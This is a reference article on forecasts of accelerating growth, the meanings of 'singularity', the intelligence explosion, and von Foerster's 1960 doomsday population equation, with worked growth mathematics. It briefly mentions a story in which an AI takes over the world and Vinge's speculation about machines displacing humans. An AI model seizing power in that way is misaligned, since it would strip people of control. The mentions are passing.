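# What futurists and AI researchers believe about accelerating growth and an intelligence explosion

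## The growth claims and the question of who holds them

Futurists publish forecasts of long-run technological change. They include forecasters who extend past trends, transhumanists (who want technology to lift the biological limits on human life) and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI). Many have argued that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. The intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965, is the narrower idea that AI progress accelerates rapidly when AI systems do the work of improving AI. The underlying process, in which each AI system designs a better one, is called recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes this process as an "abstract, futuristic idea" that AI companies have only recently begun to pursue.

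Commentators disagree about who believes in runaway growth. Some treat it as a creed that futurists and the technology industry share. An opinion piece at Common Dreams says that the philosopher William MacAskill, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the writer Nick Land and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, "among innumerable others", share a commitment to ever faster capitalist growth. The piece draws on *More Everything Forever* (2025) by the science journalist Adam Becker, which its publisher Hachette advertises as exposing Silicon Valley's "obsession with immortality, AI paradise and limitless growth". Science News' review of the book, *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, says that "a league of financial elites" believes a transhumanist future is inevitable.

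Other people say that hardly anyone serious holds such views. A researcher who expects a sudden leap to superintelligence writes in the Alignment Forum post *Foom and Doom 1* that the vast majority of AI safety researchers consider that scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified", and are amused that anyone ever believed it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has dismissed talk of an AI "singularity" as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, though his remark doesn't address how many people believe in it.

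Both positions are claims about what people believe, so polls, interviews and published forecasts can test them. Both look doubtful even before anyone counts opinions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports that many people in AI and AI safety have converged on three expectations: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He counts AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records among those who take this seriously, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody serious does. But Williams himself doubts the speed and scale, and he lists others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who accept that AI is progressing rapidly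 but doubt the rest. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also describes AI researchers as divided, with many rejecting the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Common Dreams also words the creed as a commitment to growth, which is different from a forecast of growth. Yudkowsky, who appears on the list, expects an intelligence explosion but dreads it, and he and Nate Soares have written a story in which an AI takes over the world.

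Futurists used to be easier to identify. Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, remembers a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California where the guests fell into three groups: the technology industry, academic AI researchers and futurists. A woman sat down beside him and began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. His fellow academics disliked that sort of question because earlier generations had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. By late 2026 he no longer found people so easy to sort. Anyone counting how many "futurists" hold a belief therefore has to include AI researchers and company staff, and specify exactly which belief they mean.

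### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. In mathematics it means growth at a constant percentage rate, however low. Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year. As an equation this is

dx/dt = 0.02x,

where dx/dt stands for the rate at which x is rising at a given moment. The solution is x(t) = e^(0.02t), where e is the constant 2.718… and t is the time in years. The quantity doubles about every 35 years, and the doubling time never changes. The yearly gain gets bigger in absolute terms, which is why people call exponential growth "accelerating", but the percentage stays at 2.

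Now let the growth depend on the square of x:

dx/dt = 0.02x².

At the start x is 1, so this quantity also grows at 2% a year. The rate rises to 4% when x reaches 2 and to 8% when x reaches 4. The solution is x(t) = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so any number of them takes less than 50 years. At year 50 the denominator is zero and the formula gives infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call the date at which it becomes infinite a singularity.

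Double-exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially, lies between the two. Its general form is x(t) = a^(b^t), with a and b both greater than 1. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives it from the equation dA/dt = A log(A), where A is some measure of an AI system's capability. A similar equation, dx/dt = 0.02x(1 + ln x), where ln is the natural logarithm, can be compared with the other two from the same starting point, a value of 1 and growth of 2% a year. Its solution is x(t) = e^(e^(0.02t) − 1). The first four doublings take about 26, 17, 13 and 10 years. These intervals also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, so the quantity becomes enormous but remains finite at every date.

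| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 | about 595 | no value |

The three columns are hard to tell apart for the first 25 years, so anyone measuring a real process with ordinary errors could easily pick the wrong one.

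Ord gives a general test for whether a growth equation has a singularity. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), and adding up those times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time needed to reach infinity. For f(A) = 0.02A² the total is 50 years. For f(A) = A log(A) it is infinite, so there is no singularity. Economists mostly work with a narrower family of equations, dA/dt = kA^r, in which growth is exponential when r is 1 and hyperbolic when r is greater than 1. Within that family, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, and Ord thinks this has led modellers of AI progress to conflate super-exponential growth with growth that has a singularity. Later in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is super-exponential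 because the percentage rate itself rises, but if the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

A person can forecast exponential growth without expecting the percentage growth rate to rise, and can forecast super-exponential growth without expecting a singularity. Even people who use hyperbolic equations, which reach infinity in finite time, seldom expect that to happen in reality, and Ord is not sure "whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen". They expect the equations to fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capabilities, until some limit takes hold.

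Critics do not always distinguish these claims. A summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* says that part of the hypothesis is that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, "creating exponential or hyperbolic growth", which are very different forecasts by the definitions above. A reader of the computer scientist Ed Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* agreed with him that a literal singularity was unlikely, but understood the word to mean the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and can build still better machines, at whatever speed. Felten replied that he would discuss other definitions in later posts.

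### Yudkowsky's three schools

The reader had a point, since "singularity" has long had meanings that don't involve infinity. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion has taken place, gives the term several meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky's classification is the most useful. In a 2007 post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work, he divided discussion of the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

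Yudkowsky called one school accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect only as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive, including AI. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates. He also listed Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, but with a question mark, indicating that he was unsure what Toffler believed.

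The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer cannot see. Humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and the school's core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that only a mind at least as smart could know what a smarter mind would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky compares this to chess, where a person would have to play at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The school's advocate is the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose use of "singularity" Yudkowsky regarded as the original one.

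Yudkowsky placed himself, with Good, in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds are better at making minds smarter. The strong claim is that this loop "goes FOOM", like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. For that to happen, Yudkowsky says, each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to about ten in total, including itself, before the chain died out. Above 1, the chain tends to keep growing until something outside it intervenes. In Yudkowsky's version, it grows until it reaches physical limits, by which point it has produced minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones.

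None of the six claims involves anything becoming infinite. Only the strong claim of accelerating change includes a specific type of curve, typically a plain exponential. The strong claim of the intelligence explosion explicitly allows for a rise that does not follow a smooth exponential path.

The three core claims support one another, and a person can hold all of them, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law in its present form, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecast describes a world shaped by minds beyond human understanding. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because the curve reflects the speed of human engineers, and machine minds would work at the speed of transistors. Both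 examples are Yudkowsky's. The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, at least on a strict reading. If the future after superhuman intelligence is *absolutely* unpredictable, nobody can predict that it will contain a rapid ascent to physical limits. A looser reading removes this conflict, since one might foresee that a mind will become very powerful without foreseeing what it will do. It doesn't help the forecaster, whose dates depend on the curve continuing after the point where the other schools expect it to fail or the future to become unpredictable.

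The supposed futurist creed could consistently include all three core claims, but not all three strong ones. A survey that finds broad agreement that "technology is accelerating" has measured belief in only one of the core claims.

The confusion has continued since the 2007 post. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, objected that none of the executives who make such announcements has defined the term. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026), a reply to Altman, says the word "has a precise meaning". It credits Vinge with that meaning, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself so fast that humans can no longer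 predict or control what follows. This definition combines the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, two ideas that Yudkowsky had carefully separated.

### Degrees of belief and the strong version

People differ in which claim they mean and in how firmly they hold it. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, rather than a simple acceptance or rejection of it. The median of a set of answers is the middle one when they are sorted by size. A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answered. A low rate can lead to non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't.

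Ord's view shows why it is useful to ask people how likely they think an intelligence explosion is, rather than whether they believe in one. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says that recursive self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, but that he finds one credible. A yes-or-no poll would count him as a disbeliever, though a critic could just as fairly list him among people who "take the idea seriously".

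A median credence does not measure how many people believe a claim. If five people give a claim credences of 0%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 90%, the median is 10%, but two of the five, or 40%, think the claim is likely.

To count believers, this reference uses a **strong version** of the claim, that self-improvement will take AI from about human level to far beyond it within two years. The label and the two-year limit are this reference's own. Yudkowsky's strong claim gives no number of years, and the people whose views later sections report did not endorse this wording, so deciding whether they hold the strong version takes some judgement.

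The definition deliberately does not refer to infinity, a particular curve, a date for human-level AI, or whether the result would be good. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2090 can therefore hold the strong version as firmly as someone who expects it next year. In Williams's terms, it is a claim about speed and scale. Someone who agrees only about the direction, that AI will help build better AI and progress will quicken, does not hold it.

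Belief in "recursive self-improvement" is not enough either. Ord uses the phrase for everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Conitzer took part in a working group on the subject in October 2026 whose members quickly found that they had to define the term, including whether it applies when humans still carry out some of the steps but AI makes the whole process much faster. He thought that this already seemed to be happening.

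People who expect a large but steady speed-up are the hardest to classify. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes the case of AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so that two years bring twenty years of progress at the old human pace. Whether that takes AI from human level to far beyond it depends on how far twenty years of ordinary research would have gone, and people who agree on the tenfold figure can disagree about that.

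## Accelerating change and the limits of prediction

Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known case that technological progress accelerates itself and follows smooth curves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better methods for the next, and he treated technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution. He thought most people miss this acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assume that the pace of the last few years will continue. He called this the "intuitive linear" view.

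### A growth rate that rises

Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, which makes the curve a double exponential.

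His explanation is that better computers help engineers design still better ones, while the industry also spends more and more on the effort. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, W grows as an ordinary exponential. Now let spending on computing grow exponentially too. The equation becomes

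dW/dt = kW·e^(ct),

where k and c are constants, and its solution is a double exponential. (The formula Kurzweil printed in the essay multiplies out to something slower, with t² in the exponent, but the curve he fitted to his data is a true double exponential.)

The fitted curve steepens slowly, with computing power per dollar doubling about every four years in 1900, every fourteen months in 2000 and every four months in 2100. Kurzweil wrote that progress will only "appear to explode into infinity" to people alive today, whose viewpoint is limited, and that growth rates will remain finite. He repeated the point in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he called "singularity" a metaphor and said he does not expect rates of change to become infinite. He has considered equations that do reach infinity but set them aside because finite matter and energy could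 hardly hold infinite knowledge. He prefers an equation in which knowledge, W, grows at the rate W log W, the same double-exponential equation that Ord uses. Arguments against a literal infinity, such as Felten's, therefore do not refute Kurzweil's forecast.

Kurzweil's later figures are a bigger problem for him. In the 2024 book he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that the doubling time is about sixteen months. The 2001 formula gives a factor of more than 200,000 between 2005 and 2023, with the doubling time falling below a year. The comparison is rough, because he selected the machines differently. Still, he now describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. Computing kept growing exponentially for two more decades, as he had predicted, but the growth rate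 seems to have dropped a little, while the formula implied that it would rise.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil forecasts that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Both *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, and The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quote this forecast. Plain exponential growth is nearly enough to produce that figure.

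Kurzweil says that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years. Set the rate in 2000 at 1, so that one calendar year brings one year of progress. The total for the century is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) from t = 0 to t = 100, which is

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

If the rate doubled every nine and a half years, the total would be about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Doubling every decade gives a similar total, 20,460, if each decade is assigned the rate it reaches at its end. Kurzweil may have used this shortcut, since it also yields the figure in his 2005 book for the whole twentieth century, about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. The exact sum for that century is 14.4 years. He added in 2001 that the acceleration was itself speeding up, but the forecast hardly depends on that.

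Kurzweil's unit, a year of progress, is more doubtful than his arithmetic, because nobody has an agreed way to measure it. In the notes to his 2005 book, he measures the pace of progress by how long a new communications technology takes to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years and the World Wide Web seven. He calculates from the last step in the series, between the mobile phone and the Web, that the pace doubles about every nine years, close to the decade he uses in the main text. His forecast that this century will see a thousand times as much technological change as the last therefore rests largely on how much faster Americans took up the Web than the mobile phone. It could be wrong even if all his computing charts are right.

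### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil argues that the overall capability of information technology is predictable, even though nobody can tell which company or design will win. In the questions and answers he wrote to accompany the 2005 book, he compares technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole very reliably.

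From this Kurzweil derives two dates that people often confuse. By 2029 he expects a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a human. He first gave that date in 1999 and repeated it in 2005 and 2024. Mitch Kapor, an early software entrepreneur, has bet him $10,000 that it won't happen before 2030, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil calls much harder than other interpretations of the test, so a chatbot that fools people in casual conversation would not settle the bet.

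Kurzweil places the singularity in 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a commentary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, questions this threshold because it is unclear why the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound and disruptive transformation. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 people will have extended their minds many millions of times over by connecting their brains to computers.

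Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart, so his timetable does not commit him to the strong version, which has a two-year limit. He is hard to classify, though, because he wrote in 2001 that a computer which reaches human level "will necessarily soar past it", since machines copy skills instantly and run faster than neurons. He also thinks that an AI able to pass the test in 2029 would already exceed the best humans in most fields.

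Kurzweil expects self-improvement to keep progress on its accelerating curve, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to break that curve. When some critics argued that progress must stop accelerating once it becomes too fast for humans to follow, Kurzweil answered that machines will by then be improving their own designs in ever faster cycles, as his formula for continued acceleration predicts.

Kurzweil expects technology to overcome poverty, disease and want, but he does not forecast a guaranteed paradise. In 2005 he called the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian", and in 2024 he wrote that if people fail to handle the dangers, "our very survival is in question". *Machines of Loving Grace* summarizes his view without these qualifications, as a prediction that there will be no poverty, disease or want after the singularity.

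### Vinge and the failure of prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones to cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become superhumanly intelligent through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Any one of these would be enough, but without such minds there would be no singularity, only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he still had normal progress in mind.

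Vinge used the word "singularity" because he expected a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. When they seriously tried to work out what technology would do, they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future", and the wall was getting closer. By 1993 even interplanetary empires seemed to lie beyond it, where once only galactic ones had.

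Vinge's essay uses the trend in computer hardware mainly to date its prediction. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and largely on that basis he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also explained how it might never come. Single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, and engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware. Performance would then level off in the early 2000s. Someone who thinks technological progress has been slowing for fifty years, but still expects a greater-than-human mind to be built, can agree with Vinge about how it would affect prediction.

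Vinge speculated freely about the future beyond the event horizon, despite the strong claim that it is absolutely unpredictable. The possibilities he considered included human extinction and a world in which machines treat people as people treat animals. He also distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human one from a mind of higher quality, and asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He offered these as analogies because he had nothing better to go on.

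Vinge expected a faster transition than Kurzweil did. He thought greater minds would build still greater ones on ever shorter time scales, and he imagined that "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening, humanity would be in the "Post-Human era". This is much closer to the strong version than Kurzweil's transition, which lasts from 2029 to 2045.

Kurzweil rejects the opaque wall. He admits that he finds it difficult to see past the event horizon, but thinks people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life beyond it, just as physicists reach conclusions about black holes without having visited one. Writers often attribute the same view to Kurzweil and Vinge. Honigmann (2024), reviewing Kurzweil's work for The Spectator, credits Vinge with popularising the singularity as the point at which "exponentially accelerating trends in multiple technologies" run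 out of control. That describes Kurzweil's route to the singularity better than Vinge's, which needs only one greater-than-human mind.

### Who shares these views

Kurzweil names several others who expected accelerating change. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a conclusion similar to Kurzweil's in *Mind Children* (1988), based on the progress of robotics, and later described the robots of the 2040s as humanity's "evolutionary heirs". John Smart regards the singularity as the inevitable result of what he calls the compression of matter, energy, space and time. The Australian scholar Damien Broderick wrote two books, both titled *The Spike*, on the extreme phase of acceleration that he expected within several decades. The computer scientist Bill Joy also accepted the exponential view, but concluded that people should give up some of the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil also quotes Michael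 Anissimov, who expected self-improving AI to cause a discontinuity "the likes of which I can't even begin to predict".

Kurzweil presented his view as unusual. "Almost everyone I meet has a linear view of the future", he wrote in 2005. He recalled that at a 2003 Time magazine conference, the organisers asked all the invited speakers what the next fifty years would bring. Virtually every one of them used the last fifty years as a model, and he thought that he and Joy were the main exceptions. Kurzweil has a motive to say this because he sells himself as being ahead of the crowd, and speakers at one conference are not a representative sample. Still, his account is some evidence against the idea that futurists share a belief in accelerating change.

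Endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem. On the jacket of the 2024 book, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis vouches for Kurzweil's "accurate projections", but Vint Cerf of Google writes only "Curious about the future? Read this book", which does not assess the forecasts.

*Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* lists Kapor, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen among the skeptics. All three come from the technology industry, which supposedly shares the enthusiasts' beliefs. Some professional forecasters also reject the claim that change is accelerating, including one who had compiled part of Kurzweil's evidence.

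### S-curves and the choice of milestones

To study how fast the world changes, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected other people's lists of major events in the history of life and technology, so as not to depend on his own selection. He merged the events into 28 clusters that he called canonical milestones. Kurzweil reprinted them in 2005 as evidence of smooth acceleration, but Modis argued that they fit an S-curve, on which change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century and would slow afterward.

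The two readings are hard to separate because an S-curve begins as an exponential. In the standard equation,

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L),

The percentage growth rate falls as x approaches the ceiling, L. When x is a tenth of L, the quantity still grows at nine-tenths of its original percentage rate, so someone early on the curve would have trouble seeing that there was a ceiling.

Kurzweil had already answered the general objection in 2001. He agrees that every particular technology follows an S-curve, and he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019. But when one method runs out, he says, another takes over, and the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. By then computing had changed methods four times, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit but doesn't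 expect anyone to approach it this century. This is a good reply to people who point to the end of Moore's law, although past successions don't guarantee another. It is weaker against Modis, who fits the S-curve to the whole history of change rather than to a single technology.

The milestones on Kurzweil's chart are open to doubt. Two billion years pass between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Each interval is roughly half the time from its first event to the publication of his book. People remember the recent past in more detail, so anyone who picks events this way will find them clustered near the present. Someone in 1800 could have drawn a similar chart with the events clustered around 1800.

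Kurzweil replies that the trend does not depend on his selection of events, because it appears in all fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself, but it does not rule out a bias common to all the lists, which could arise because their compilers all lived at about the same time.

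Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, counted innovations instead of measuring the gaps between them. In a 2005 paper he took several thousand important innovations from a published history of science and technology, divided the number in each period by the world's population, and found that the rate per person had peaked in 1873 and declined since. Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary. The complaint is reasonable, but Kurzweil's own lists also relied on other people's judgement of what was important. John Smart replied that much innovation now happens inside machines and systems where people no longer notice it. That may be true, but it makes innovation harder for either side to count.

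Huebner divided innovations by population, which grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per person could fall by three-quarters while the yearly total still rose. His result, if it holds, would show that each person contributes less than before, but Kurzweil's claim is about the total pace of change. A falling contribution per person still counts against Kurzweil indirectly, because he says that each advance makes the next one easier.

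### Rising complexity

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves pressed that last point in a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require neuroscience to accelerate massively, but Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow it down. In a passage that The Dish quotes, they say that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

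Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking. He also argued that the design that grows into a brain must be far simpler than the finished organ, because the compressed genome holds at most about 100 million bytes, perhaps a billionth of the information in an adult brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that nobody has to understand the brain, since scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

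Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look right about neuroscience but wrong about how much it mattered to AI. Kurzweil had expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain by 2025, and nobody has one. But engineers built the AI systems he cites in 2024 as steps towards general intelligence, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, by training them on enormous amounts of text and other data, not by scanning brains. This is closest to the route of building something from scratch. AI advanced this far without the expected neuroscience, which weakens the complexity brake. It also means that Kurzweil's dates have held up better than his account of how people would meet them.

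Allen and Greaves were arguing mostly about timing. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of reading notes, quotes them as conceding that "this kind of singularity might one day occur", although they thought it was very far off. A survey that asked only whether a singularity is possible might have grouped them with Kurzweil.

The writer Ramez Naam makes a version of the complexity objection that does not depend on the brain. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so intelligence would level off at about twice that of the first AI. On his analysis, AI takes off only if the difficulty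 of design rises roughly in line with intelligence, or more slowly.

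## Growth that reaches infinity at a date

Kurzweil considered equations that reach infinity and rejected them. The best-known attempt to fit one to real data concerned human population. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and the curve went to infinity in November 2026.

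That date has now passed. According to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), there were about 8.3 billion people a month before it, and demographers in dozens of countries were worried about falling birth rates.

### The doomsday curve

In the usual model of a growing population, crowding slows growth and the numbers follow an S-curve. This works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humans might differ because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better against the hazards of nature. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

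dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k),

where a and k are constants that they estimated from the data. Their best value for k was 0.99, which makes growth depend on almost exactly the square of the population. This is the hyperbolic growth described in the first section. The solution is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. On this curve the population doubles each time about half of the remaining years go by. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17. By the end of 2025 the population would be doubling every six months, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out.

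The formula matched almost two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7%. According to the paper, the evidence available in their own times would have let Charlemagne predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper also includes a backward calculation, which puts a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

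Commentators disagree about when population stopped following the curve. In his 2010 review *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg says that population has not fitted it since 1970. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, puts the change at around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was above the curve in 1994.

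The dates differ because the growth rate fell below the formula's rate long before the total population fell below the formula's total. The formula requires a growth rate of about 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.7% in 1970 and 3% in 1994. The real rate was higher than this in the late 1960s, when it peaked at about 2.1%, and then it fell. But by then the population was larger than the formula predicted, and the formula's total didn't exceed it until the early 1990s. The gap then grew quickly. The formula gives almost 11 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion, and two trillion for mid-October 2026.

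So for more than twenty years, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was doing well, even though growth had stopped accelerating. The same could happen with any curve of this kind, including the ones people now fit to economic output or AI.

### Whether the authors believed it

Von Foerster's paper, which looks like the clearest case of scientists asserting that something will become infinite on a given day, has a subtitle that makes this conditional on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), published when the paper was new, said that von Foerster "does not really believe" people will breed until they fill the universe. He was using the equation to draw attention to the claim that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble.

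The exact day was a joke too. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the authors gave their date a margin of five and a half years either way. Taken literally, the margin runs until 2032, but the curve has already failed.

In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, its main author and an early supporter of Rocha's career, and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. On Rocha's reading, von Foerster wanted to show that people cannot predict a complex system from its past, because such systems adapt. He thinks von Foerster also wanted to show that humanity should limit its own numbers before the planet did. Rocha's memory of old conversations with someone he admired would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with what Time reported in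 1960.

The paper ends with a plan for avoiding doomsday. It proposes a control mechanism, called a "peoplo-stat", to keep population at a chosen level. This meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and the paper mentions heavy taxes on larger families as one way to do it. Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a fair criticism of the equation, but the paper did recommend having fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk, and it fell mostly without such taxes.

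In 1961 Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* that most demographers had taken the whole paper as a joke and that its theory couldn't withstand scrutiny. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied by suggesting that Coale find a physicist to help him with the equations, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. They titled a later reply "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which is listed in Stuart Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population*. A projection shows what would happen if a trend continued, while a forecast includes the further claim that it will. Most of the confusion about who believes in infinite growth comes from treating projections as forecasts.

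The press did this again in 2026. Newsweek ran Gibbs's article under a headline saying that the scientists "got it all wrong", and DeGeurin wrote that they had predicted humanity's last breath for the autumn. Both articles are partly playful, but a critic who relied on them would conclude that all three scientists believed in infinite growth, and there is no good evidence that any of them did.

### Which models of the singularity reach infinity

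Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time, but Sandberg writes that "few, if any, hold this to be plausible". Five others are close to Yudkowsky's three schools: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. The remaining three are a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a society of machines; a crisis brought on by growing complexity; and the point at which growth begins to slow, the meaning used by Modis and others.

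The one possible exception he mentions is the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. The universe's inhabitants would experience endless time before that end, so Tipler's idea has little to do with a forecast for this century.

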